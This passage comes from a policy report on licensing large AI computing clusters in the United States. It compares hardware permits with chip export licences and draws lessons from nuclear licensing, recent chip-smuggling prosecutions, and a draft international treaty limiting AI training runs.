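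The hardware permit would probably lose much of this advantage if it required cloud companies to refuse customers who lacked a training permit, because a court would then also have to consider whether the training permit was lawful. Hardware permits are therefore legally safest when they cover only security and record-keeping, but they then do the least to enforce rules on models.

If a court did treat the permits as a restraint on speech, the procedure would matter a great deal. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a quick decision and prompt access to a judge, and put the burden of proof on the government. The 2024 bill put the burden on the applicant and set a deadline that the agency might miss. A blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would do better on this test because the government would have to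 go to court to block or halt a system.

Supporters can't rely much on radio licences as a precedent either. The Supreme Court upheld radio licensing in 1943 because two stations can't use the same frequency in the same place, whereas one company's cluster doesn't interfere with another's.

More recently, the Cato Institute has argued that the government's export controls on Fable and Mythos can affect users' free speech far more than pressure against particular kinds of speech can. Withdrawing a hardware permit could have the same effect, since everybody who used models on that cluster would lose them at once.

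Some states have gone further than the First Amendment. In April 2025 Montana became the first to pass a "right to compute" law, which protects owning and using computing resources, and Ohio legislators have introduced a similar bill, according to State Policy Network's *Right to Compute Explained*. Such a law would make a state permit harder to defend, but a valid federal permit law would override it.

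The 2024 bill would also have limited the power of courts and Congress over the agency's rules. A court could set aside a stricter definition only if there was clear and convincing evidence that doing so would pose no major security risk, or if the agency had exceeded its authority. If Congress rejected a rule, the agency could issue it again after changing one important number by 20%. For example, if Congress rejected a threshold of 10,000 chips, the agency could set one of 8,000. thezvi defended much of the bill but wanted this clause removed.

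### Favouritism and retaliation

Officials who can refuse a permit can also favour their friends. thezvi, who named Elon Musk as somebody a future administration might turn down, thought the problem had no clean solution. If everyone who meets the written rules gets a permit, the rules have to be strict enough to stop a company determined to get round them. If officials may judge whether a company respects the spirit of the rules, they can be gentler with responsible companies, but they can also favour the companies they like.

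Events in 2026 made this a practical worry. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, notes that the administration was already in court trying to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" when it imposed the June export controls on the company's models. OpenAI got approval for the broad launch of GPT-5.6 on 8 July, less than two weeks after its limited preview. The Center concedes that the action against Anthropic's Mythos model may have been legitimate, but outsiders can't check this while the criteria are secret.

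Politicians also seem to have had more influence than technical staff. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Treasury and Commerce secretaries and several presidential aides took part in early White House discussions about Mythos, and that CAISI's head held technical meetings the following Monday.

The 2024 bill had some protection against this. Besides the random panels, it barred senior officials from owning AI stocks and from lobbying for three years after leaving. Nobody could take these posts if they had worked at a frontier developer in the previous three years. These rules guard against officials who want to please the industry, but they do less to stop a president who wants to punish one company, because the president would appoint the agency's head.

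The agency's funding could also bias it. Reason objects that the agency would have an incentive to impose more fines and fees because they would provide its income. Congress could remove that incentive by directing fines to the general budget and fixing the fees in advance. If 80 large sites shared an annual budget of $84 million, each would pay about $1 million a year, less than 0.1% of the price of a 30,000-chip cluster.

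The narrow hardware criteria leave less room for bias, and written reasons for each refusal would make it easier to spot when the agency had treated a company differently from its rivals. The current House draft gives no federal agency a veto, as IAPP's *A view from DC* notes, so it avoids the problem almost entirely.

### Delay

If a cluster of 30,000 H100s costs $1.5 billion and loses its value evenly over five years, leaving it idle for 60 days costs

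$1.5 billion × 60 ÷ (5 × 365) = $49 million.

This is about 3% of the purchase price, before any appeal. An operator that needed the bill's four permits one after another could wait 240 days.

Much of this loss is avoidable. Large data centres take a year or more to build, so a company could apply with its plans and have an answer long before the chips arrived. The delay would hurt mainly when plans changed late, as they often do in this industry, for example because a faster chip became available. The record size for a single site has been growing 3.3-fold a year, or about 22% during one 60-day review. Approving a maximum size in advance would avoid repeated reviews, provided it was set in FLOP/s.

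Congress could also treat an application as approved if the agency does not respond within 60 days. That would protect applicants from delays, but a badly understaffed agency would approve clusters that nobody had examined.

Green-Lowe thinks it very unlikely that "three extra weeks" of model testing by American developers would let China overtake the United States. That may well be right, but the argument was about the 2025 bill's audits, and it doesn't justify holding up every extension of a cluster for a 60-day review, which lasts almost three times as long.

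### Large operators and newcomers

Paperwork is a small part of what a permit would cost. AEI's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* asked language models to estimate the work needed to comply with the RAISE Act and got 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year. That would cost about $60,000 to $160,000 at the blended rate of $56.40 an hour that AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* quotes from an official estimate for a privacy rule. The estimate is rough, and a permit would need more work than the RAISE Act's reports, but even ten times as much work would cost at most about 0.1% of the price of a $1.5 billion cluster.

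Waiting and uncertainty would hurt newcomers more than established companies. A company that borrowed the whole $1.5 billion at 10% interest would pay about $25 million over 60 days while its chips earned nothing. Google or Amazon could serve customers from other clusters while they waited for a permit. A lender might also refuse to finance a newcomer's first cluster until the permit arrived.

The 2024 bill also exempted existing systems from its permit requirements. This would have kept current services running, but new competitors would have had to pass tests that incumbents' systems skipped. It would be fairer to give existing operators temporary permits and require them all to apply for full ones within, say, two years.

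However, the bill waived fees for research and open-source projects, and a high hardware threshold would leave out most small companies. Green-Lowe's letter says that the bill exempted harmless systems such as weather models, although the fast-track form for these systems was not quite an exemption. The serious effect on competition would fall on companies trying to build their first very large cluster. There are few such companies, but they are the most likely source of new competition at the frontier.

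### How nuclear licensing has worked

The United States has licensed nuclear reactors and radioactive materials for decades, and its record shows that a permit system can be too slow in some cases and too quick in others. The company behind two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in March 2008 and received its licence in February 2012. If the largest AI site kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would become about a hundred times bigger in that time. A reactor is much harder to assess than a data centre's security, but the example shows how long a decision can take when Congress sets no firm deadline. In 2025 President Trump ordered the Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months.

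Licences for radioactive materials are a closer match for chips, because many businesses use small quantities and the danger comes from collecting a lot. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported that its staff had invented a company and obtained a real materials licence in 28 days without anyone visiting the premises. They altered copies of the licence so that they could order far more material than it allowed. They had also applied in Maryland, but withdrew when officials wanted to see the site.

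The Commission tightened its checks, but in a second test, published in 2016, one of three fake companies still got a licence. A hardware regulator should therefore visit every applicant, and chip sellers should check a buyer's permit and remaining allowance with the registry rather than rely on the buyer's documents.

The Commission has a mixed record on shutting down nuclear plants. In 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had slept on duty, and the plant did not restart for two years. In late 2001, however, it let the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio run about six weeks past the date its staff had proposed for a safety inspection. Workers then found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a steel lining less than half an inch thick. The Commission's inspector general concluded that it had waited largely to limit the owner's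 financial losses.

An AI regulator would face the same pressure, because suspending a 30,000-chip cluster would cost its owner about $800,000 a day in lost value alone. Congress could reduce the pressure by specifying in law which failures automatically suspend a permit, such as refusing an inspection or being unable to account for 1% of the chips.

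## Export licences and how they overlap with hardware permits

The United States already licenses AI chips, but only for foreign destinations and foreign buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency Van Beek wanted to put in charge of domestic clusters, has controlled these exports since 2022. Smugglers have tried to get around the controls with billions of dollars at stake, so the export system offers the best available evidence of how well a hardware permit would withstand deliberate evasion.

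### How an export licence works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence to export goods with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau sorts these goods into numbered categories. Category 3A090 covers the most powerful AI chips and 4A090 covers computers containing them, so an exporter can't avoid the rule by shipping whole servers.

A chip's category depends mainly on its "total processing performance". This score multiplies the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 gets almost the same score with 8-bit and 16-bit numbers:

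1,979 × 8 = 15,832

990 × 16 = 15,840.

A score of 4,800 or more puts a chip in the stricter part of 3A090. A second measure divides the score by the chip's area, so that a designer can't avoid the rule by selling several small chips instead of a large one. The score also ignores the doubled speed that Nvidia advertises for calculations that skip zeros. A hardware permit could use the same score and avoid the fourfold ambiguity in the Biden order's threshold. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would count as about 158 million whichever number format its owner used.

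The exporter applies for the licence, although somebody else will use the chips. The application names the buyer, any middlemen, the final user and the intended use. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy can review it alongside Commerce. Under a 1995 executive order, the government should decide within 90 days or refer the case to the President. Officials mainly check whether the chips could reach a foreign military or a blacklisted company, and they don't assess the safety of any model. They can attach conditions to the licence, such as a ban on resale.

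Whether an export needs a licence depends on the destination as well as the chip. Rules from October 2023 required a licence for China and several dozen other countries, and for any company headquartered in China, wherever it received the chips. Exporters could generally send the same chips to a Singaporean or Malaysian company without a licence, which gave Chinese buyers a reason to look for partners in Southeast Asia.

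### The AI Diffusion Rule and its withdrawal

A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended the licence requirement to most of the world. Eighteen close allies could have bought chips with few limits, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes would have got almost none. Every other country would have faced a cap, initially about 50,000 H100s through 2027. Companies could have got more by having their data centres approved, which required them to meet security standards and keep most of their computing power in the United States and allied countries.

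The rule also required a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It came closer than any other US measure to licensing hardware and models together, but it covered only transfers abroad.

On 13 May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. Companies would have had to comply with most of the rule two days later. Officials called it burdensome and complained that it downgraded friendly countries to a second tier. The older licence requirements stayed in force.

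### Case-by-case licences for China

Policy on China then changed direction several times, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*. Nvidia had designed its H20 chip to fall just below the existing limits. The administration banned its sale to China in April 2025, allowed it again in July, and in December agreed to sales of the far more powerful H200 and AMD's MI325X. White House adviser David Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to depend on American chips than for China to develop its own.

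In January 2026 the Bureau put this into a formal rule. It had previously reviewed licence applications for these chips with a "presumption of denial", meaning it refused them by default. It now reviews them case by case. Exporters must certify, among other things, that their Chinese customers check their own users well enough to keep the chips from the Chinese military. Total shipments of each chip may not exceed half of its American sales, and the Treasury collects a 25% tariff.

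Khawam estimates that the cap would still let China acquire nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents. If one company could run them all as a single cluster at 40% of their peak speed, it would finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in about three days.

The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Congress in February that Nvidia "must live with" the conditions. Critics doubt that anyone can enforce them. Egan and Sanders of the Center for a New American Security pointed out that a buyer can redirect chips once they are inside China, and that some of the likeliest buyers have documented links to its military. The critics seem to have the stronger argument, because the Bureau can't make a surprise visit to a Chinese data centre, and the exporter that signs the certificate relies on what its customer chooses to disclose.

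The rule didn't immediately lead to large sales. In March, Khawam said both governments were using approvals for leverage, with Beijing telling companies to pause orders and Washington's terms delaying shipments.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require exporters to track advanced chips after they leave the United States. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably reveal whether somebody has diverted a chip to a forbidden destination. The mechanism could be in hardware, firmware or software, such as the timing checks described earlier, or a physical measure, such as an audit at the buyer's site. The Commerce Department would choose which kind to require, and would need to require only one.

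The deadlines are long. If the committee's version became law in December 2026, its main steps would be due as follows.

| Step | Latest date |
| --- | --- |
| Require a basic mechanism on exported chips | December 2027 |
| Require reports when a mechanism can't rule out diversion, or when there is evidence of tampering | December 2027 |
| Finish an assessment of better mechanisms | December 2028 |
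| Require better mechanisms, if the department wants them | December 2030 |

The original bill of May 2025 allowed 180 days for each of the first two steps and one year for the assessment. It also obliged the department to require suitable improvements, whereas the committee's version only permits the department to do so. Rehman suspects that pressure from the chip industry caused the changes. The time limits are maximums, so the department could move faster if it wanted to.

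Rehman, who claims no legal training, also objects that the bill describes audits only as "periodic", which could make them predictable. The wording doesn't prevent surprise visits, and the department could require them in its regulations. But a company could argue that an annual appointment satisfies the Act. Adding "unannounced" to the bill would settle this.

The basic mechanism must use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law. A chipmaker could argue that anything still in testing on that day falls outside the first requirement, which would favour paperwork and site visits over timing checks.

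The Act would also allow, but not require, the department to record the location and user of every exported chip. If the department used this power, it would have a chip registry for everywhere except the United States.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a say over exports to China, Russia and a few other countries. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. The version it approved has two tiers, according to Khawam.

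For chips such as the H200, the Commerce Department would have to notify two congressional committees at least 30 days before approving a licence. Congress could then block the sale by passing a joint resolution, which the President could veto. The procedure comes from the law on arms sales, under which members have introduced about 300 such resolutions without stopping a sale. The practical benefit is that officials would have to defend a licence publicly before granting it. In arms sales, committee leaders also raise objections informally earlier in the process, and the State Department usually waits until it has dealt with them.

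The department would have to refuse every licence for more powerful chips, such as Nvidia's best Blackwell models, and for any chip first sold after 1 January 2026 that reached even the lower tier. The date rule targets products like the H20, which companies design to fall just under a limit. Operators could likewise design their clusters to fall just under a domestic threshold.

The bill would cancel existing licences for covered chips and pause new ones until 14 days after the administration sends Congress a plan for keeping the American lead in AI. American cloud companies that meet security and ownership standards could send chips to data centres in most other countries without some of the usual licences, provided they kept ownership and control.

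### Remote access

A Chinese developer doesn't need to import a chip if it can rent one over the internet. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Senator Tim Scott, the committee's chair, raised reports of Chinese developers using advanced American chips this way in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic treated remote use as an export, but only for particular models.

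The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would amend the 2018 Act to let the department control foreigners' remote use of listed hardware. It's the export measure most like a hardware permit, because the duty would continue for as long as the customer rented the chips. It could also apply to a data centre in Virginia whose chips never left the country.

The licence requirement would be only as effective as the customer checks used to enforce it, since a Chinese developer could rent computing power through a foreign subsidiary or a reseller.

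### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

An earlier export bill, the GAIN AI Act, would have made chipmakers serve American customers first. Its sponsors tried to attach it to last year's defence bill. The Senate passed it, but negotiators dropped it after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia. In July 2026 members of Congress began trying to attach three new measures, which Beijing denounced as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

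This time the measures survived the negotiations, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the agreed text on 8 December. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) lists the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) reports that businesses would have to track their chips and Congress would gain power over advanced chip exports.

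Chris McGuire, a former official on President Biden's National Security Council, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the text would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for the next 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. The January version of the OVERWATCH Act fixed its technical limits for longer, at least 24 months after the administration delivered its plan.

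The House could vote within days of the release, and both chambers still have to pass the bill. Before the text came out, Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expected President Trump to sign a defence bill even with chip measures in it, because Trump wants the military spending, according to Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026). That prediction still looks reasonable.

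None of the reported chip measures would require a permit to own or run a cluster in the United States, so an American developer could still buy 100,000 Blackwell chips for its own use without seeking permission.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

Nobody has a count of smuggled chips. The best-known estimate, from the Center for a New American Security, is that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand reached China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because the researchers relied on press reports and other indirect evidence.

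In July 2025 the Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and people in the trade to find that at least $1 billion of advanced Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. At the earlier figure of $50,000 a chip, that is 20,000 chips in a quarter, or 80,000 a year. The price is uncertain because smugglers charge a premium and newer chips cost more, but the result falls within the first range.

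Court cases provide a third measure. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men over servers worth about $2.5 billion (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). At the same $50,000 per chip, this would be about 50,000 chips, which in one cluster could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 58 days. If the allegation is right, the bottom of the Center's range looks too low, although some of the alleged dealing took place in 2025.

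Prosecutions can only set a minimum for the amount of smuggling, because they include only the schemes that investigators found. The cases also vary widely in size. In a second case that March, prosecutors accused three people of seeking chips worth millions of dollars, not billions, for shipment through Thailand, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*.

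Even the Center's median is less than a sixth of the 900,000 H200-equivalents that could be sold legally under the January 2026 rule. If officials granted licences up to that cap, perfect enforcement would therefore do little to limit China's supply.

### The server case and Megaspeed

The three men charged in March had worked for or with Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. They were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a former sales manager; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. Prosecutors allege that they used false documents and dummy servers to mislead inspectors, according to MCAC's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

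A new indictment on 8 December connected the case to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company and Nvidia customer. It added a fourth man, Shuwei Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company. Prosecutors allege that Shao financed servers for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated their shipment to China, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026).

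Super Micro's own controls had partly worked, as it stopped dealing with Megaspeed in February 2025. Prosecutors allege that Liaw then asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company, and that Liaw's messages named Megaspeed as the real buyer, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). If these were the usual eight-chip servers, the order was for more than 8,000 chips. Nvidia did not put Megaspeed on its own no-sell list until June.

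The case has become linked to a political scandal. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has acknowledged an affair with a former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, whom US officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the accusation, and the indictment does not name Alice Huang or allege wrongdoing by her. Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* that three House committees and the Senate Banking Committee then sought testimony.

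Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told senators on 3 December that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", but maintained that Nvidia had followed the law (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) noted that this was the first time Huang had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced AI chips were smuggled to China. The senators also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December.

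Much of this remains unproved.

| Claim | Position on 9 December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Smugglers have got Nvidia chips into China | Huang accepts this, and Sun pleaded guilty in October to conspiring to break export law |
| The scheme involved more than $2.5 billion of servers | Allegation. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and awaits trial; Chang and Shao are fugitives |
| Megaspeed helped to divert servers | Allegation. Prosecutors have not charged the company, which denies wrongdoing |
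| Super Micro took part as a company | Prosecutors have not charged it. It blames "three rogue individuals" |
| Nvidia broke export law | No finding. Nvidia is examining possible violations, and the attorney general has said there is no evidence that Huang broke the law |

### What a domestic regulator could learn from smuggling

The alleged Japanese order shows the risk of front companies. Super Micro refused one customer, but the same customer could allegedly return under another name. The registry checks proposed earlier for chip sellers would make this harder if sellers could deliver only to the site on the buyer's permit, because the front company would then need premises, power and an inspection of its own. A front company with a real data centre and spare room could still take delivery and then resell the chips, so the regulator would have to count them again later.

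A regulator could make an easier improvement by notifying all sellers on the day it suspends a permit. The two companies made their decisions four months apart. Each ran its own blacklist, and neither could rely on the other to pass on a warning.

Heavy penalties don't seem to be enough. Breaking export law can already bring 20 years in prison, about as much as the 2024 model bill threatened for its worst offences. American authorities have been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, and the first indictment linking it to diversion came about two years later. A large training run takes only a few months, so a permit system would have to detect an unlicensed cluster while it was running.

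Enforcement abroad has also had very few staff. The Center for a New American Security found in 2025 that the Bureau had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Smuggling under those conditions is weak evidence that hardware rules can't work, since it may have more to do with understaffing.

A domestic regulator would have some large advantages over export enforcers. American inspectors can't check chips that have reached China, and the new owner can run them openly. Anyone who evaded a domestic permit would have to hide a cluster's power use and heat from local officials for as long as it ran. There would usually be less reason to evade the rules, too, because an American developer could apply for a permit, while many Chinese buyers had no legal way to get the chips.

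An export officer only has to notice that a chip has crossed a border, but a domestic regulator would sometimes have to detect a move across town or a change of use. Past chip smuggling is therefore most useful as evidence of how well sales records, customer checks and inspections work. It provides almost no evidence on whether a regulator could supervise what a lawful owner does with its chips.

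### The two regimes compared

Nvidia can sell 30,000 H100s to a cloud company in Virginia without an export licence, but it would need one to send eight of them to Beijing. A hardware permit would apply to the Virginia cluster but not to the eight chips.

| | Export licence | Hardware permit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Keep powerful chips from rival states and their companies | Make sure that large clusters at home are secure and follow the rules on models |
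| Trigger | A transfer, judged by chip, destination and buyer | Owning, assembling or running hardware above a threshold |
| Who applies | The exporter | The owner or operator |
| Legal authority | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Almost certainly a new law |
| Challenge to a refusal | Very limited review in court | Appeal to a board and then the courts, under the 2024 model bill |
| After delivery | Conditions on use, with occasional checks that need foreign cooperation | Inspections, new approval for expansion, and suspension |

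The most important difference between export licences and hardware permits is how much control the regulator keeps after delivery. Most scrutiny under an export licence happens before the sale, while the exporter still has the chips and wants the money. Afterwards, the Bureau can blacklist the buyer or prosecute people it can reach, but it usually can't recover the chips. A domestic permit holder needs the regulator's approval for as long as it runs the cluster.

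The Chip Security Act would narrow this difference by requiring checks on chips after they are sold, and the remote-access requirement would narrow it by regulating how they are used. The US government might then supervise an exported chip more closely than the same chip in the United States.

Export licences and domestic hardware permits would still differ in law. The 2018 Act exempts the Bureau's decisions from the ordinary law on how agencies make rules and defend them in court, on the theory that exports are a matter of foreign policy. That would be a poor basis for deciding which American companies may run computers, especially if a court thought the permits affected speech. Congress could give the Bureau a domestic role, but would need to write separate procedures for that role.

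### What a permit could reuse

Besides the performance score, a hardware regulator could copy the "validated end user" status that the Bureau created for foreign data centres in 2024. An operator described its security, customers and supply chain, accepted inspections and filed regular reports. In return, exporters could supply its approved sites without a new licence for each shipment. The status closely resembles a site permit and involves most of the same questions that the 2024 model bill would have required. Its forms and security standards could work equally well for data centres in the United States.

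A registry of exported chips could overlap almost completely with one for hardware permits. If the Commerce Department recorded the location and user of each exported chip, adding the chips that stayed in the United States would complete the list. Chipmakers might also find it simpler to put the same tracking feature in every chip than to make a separate version for export. American owners would then already have the feature, though lawmakers would have to decide whether to require them to switch it on.

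Duplication would be most annoying in customer checks. A cloud company in Virginia with a Chinese customer might have to check the customer's owners and intended use for a remote-access licence, then check them again as a condition of its hardware permit. One file could serve both agencies if they asked for the same facts. The export official would look at who controlled the customer, and the permit official would look at whether the customer had approval for a large training run.

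An American company's foreign sites could also come under both export licensing and domestic hardware permits. If an operator permit were based on total capacity, 20,000 chips in Malaysia might count towards the company's threshold at home and also need an export licence. Congress could avoid a double review by accepting one security inspection for both. It could also make a domestic permit the way to qualify for the OVERWATCH Act's easier export terms. Cloud companies would then get more from a permit than permission to operate, and the government could check their security before their chips went abroad.

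Export licences and hardware permits would both depend on records from chipmakers, which also have obligations to other governments. Nvidia's top lawyer told Congress that the company had agreed to "non-public" conditions with Chinese regulators to get a deal approved, according to PBS News' *Nvidia and China agreed to ‘non-public’ conditions for key technology, testimony shows* (2026). A registry law could require chipmakers to disclose any agreement that affected their reports.

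### Where the aims conflict

Supporters of export controls generally want American developers to have more chips, because the controls are meant to slow foreign rivals. The GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers priority, but a hardware permit system would sometimes delay or refuse purchases by the same buyers. An agency charged with preserving the American lead would find it hard to reject a top American developer's application, even if that developer had poor security.

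The two aims can also support each other. If export controls limit rivals' hardware, a country has more time to be careful with its own, which makes a domestic permit easier to accept. A 60-day review matters less if the nearest foreign competitor is a year behind than if it is two months behind. This argument depends on the controls working, and licences for 900,000 advanced chips would weaken it far more than the known smuggling cases do.

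The January 2026 rule would also link export licences to hardware permits, apparently unintentionally, because it limits shipments of a chip to China to half of its American sales. If a permit system reduced American purchases of the H200 by 100,000, the Chinese limit would fall by 50,000. Faster domestic approvals would raise it, so a decision about security in the United States could change how many chips Nvidia may sell in China. Congress could avoid this by setting a fixed export limit.

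Export licences have also become part of trade negotiations, as the reversals over the H20 showed. A government can defend this for foreign sales, where it has always weighed security against diplomacy and money. A domestic permit that depended on the state of talks with Beijing or on a company's relations with the White House would be much harder to defend. The safest arrangement would be for both agencies to share a registry and inspectors, with different officials deciding on exports and domestic clusters under different rules.

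## Chips outside the permitting country

An American official could refuse a permit for a cluster in Virginia, but not for one in Shenzhen. Strict permits might therefore push companies to build their next clusters abroad, where no regulator would check them. Even if no American company moved, strict permits might slow down American developers while Chinese rivals, who would remain outside the permit system, carried on as before.

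### Where the chips are

Most of the world's large clusters are within reach of American law for now. Gomes cites 2025 data from Epoch AI showing that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China had about 15%. The American share is even larger in Epoch's newer list of the largest sites, though that list probably undercounts China, where operators publish less about their data centres.

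Based on the 2025 figures, matching permits in the United States and China could cover about 90% of this computing power if the thresholds were low enough. But even a small share can be dangerous. If China has 15% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that existed in March 2026, it has about 3 million. One percent of those would match the 30,000-chip cluster in the earlier examples, which is enough for a 10^26 FLOP training run.

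A company that wanted to leave the permitting country could find GPUs elsewhere. Gomes also cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, which found that 30 countries had public cloud regions with GPUs. The United States and China had 49 such regions between them, and the rest of the world had 52. The count covers locations, not their capacity, and many of the 52 are probably small.

### Whether clusters would move

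An owner could avoid most of the delay from a 60-day review by applying early. Moving abroad would mean finding a site and a power supply in another country, and often getting an export licence for the chips. Hardly any company would do that to avoid an inspection of its locks and customer records. A refusal or a long halt on training would be a much stronger reason to leave.

Developers who rent chips can move more easily than those who own them because, as Ansari points out, a cloud customer can switch to a provider in a less regulated country. A permit for American clusters would not stop this, but a training permit could, if it applied to American developers wherever they rented their chips.

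Gomes warns that restrictions would drive users elsewhere, based partly on smuggling under export controls. Those controls deny some buyers the chips altogether, so the smuggling is weaker evidence about a permit that most applicants would get. Gomes also thinks that monitored clouds with subsidised access would keep more users where auditors can see them. A quick, predictable permit might do the same.

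### Who can make the chips

The United States and its allies have some influence over foreign clusters because few companies can make the parts. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. Most AI chips are made with versions of a single TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants can run. Two or three companies also dominate the production of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

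Experts disagree about how well China can make its own chips. One assessment that Ansari cites calls Chinese chipmaking "generations behind" in areas such as the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Another describes Chinese chips as approaching parity with recent Western designs. Both could be right, because Chinese companies might be able to design good chips but not manufacture them in large numbers.

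Ansari gives no figures for Chinese output, but Chinese buyers pay a premium for smuggled Nvidia chips, which suggests that local factories can't supply enough good substitutes. The premium doesn't show how large the shortage is or how long it will last. Beijing told companies in March 2026 to pause orders for American chips, so it may be willing to accept some shortage to gain leverage or help its own chipmakers.

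Export controls could also shorten the period in which they are effective. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls backfire by speeding up the development of the rival's chip industry, while lax ones allow persistent evasion. The model shows how this could happen, but doesn't measure how much it has happened in China.

### Three kinds of foreign cluster

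How much influence the United States would have depends on who owns the cluster and where the chips come from.

| Foreign cluster | What American rules could reach | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An American company builds abroad | The company, including its total capacity and security | Inspectors need the host country's consent |
| A foreign company uses chips of American design | The sale, its conditions and any on-chip licence | Ordinary chips that it already owns |
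| A foreign company uses its own country's chips | Some of the equipment and memory used to make them | The cluster itself |

An operator permit based on total capacity would cover an American company's foreign sites, which a site permit would not. The company would have a strong reason to comply, because it could lose the permit for its clusters at home. But it might instead sell the foreign site to a separate company and rent it back. The government would then need a rule covering the computing power that the American company rents.

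A foreign company with Nvidia chips would not need an American hardware permit, so the United States would have to attach its conditions to the sale. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect checks on exported chips to be among the first uses of hardware verification. Many buyers in countries that the United States suspects of re-exporting chips would like to prove they follow the rules. If the chips also needed an on-chip licence, American officials could refuse to renew it.

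A Chinese company running Huawei chips would not need an American permit. The United States could press its allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment, but that would have little effect on factories that already have it. The United States would need China's agreement to inspect the company's chips or limit what the company trains on them.

### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that considers superhuman AI a threat to human survival. They have drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop the development of such AI.

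The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. It also bans using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs written approval from both the American and the Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no approval.

Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility. Governments have 120 days to register these clusters and must update the register at least every 90 days. Inspectors, cameras and sensors monitor how the chips are used, and operators must switch off any chips that inspectors can't check well enough. Owners keep their chips, but may have to move small clusters into larger data centres and use them remotely.

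Sixteen H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A hidden cluster just below the limit could therefore complete a run that needs approval, but would struggle to complete a banned one.

Finding all the clusters above the limit would be very hard. The 15 million H100-equivalents missing from Epoch's site data in March would be enough for about 900,000 clusters of 16. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find sites of around 10,000 chips, but are unsure about sites of 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. A milder treaty could keep the declarations and inspections but apply them only to sites with at least 10,000 chips.

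Better algorithms would make the limit harder to maintain. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. To offset that, the limit would have to drop from 16 chips to about five after one year and to fewer than two after two years. They therefore also want to restrict research on more efficient training and better AI chips, which goes far beyond a hardware permit.

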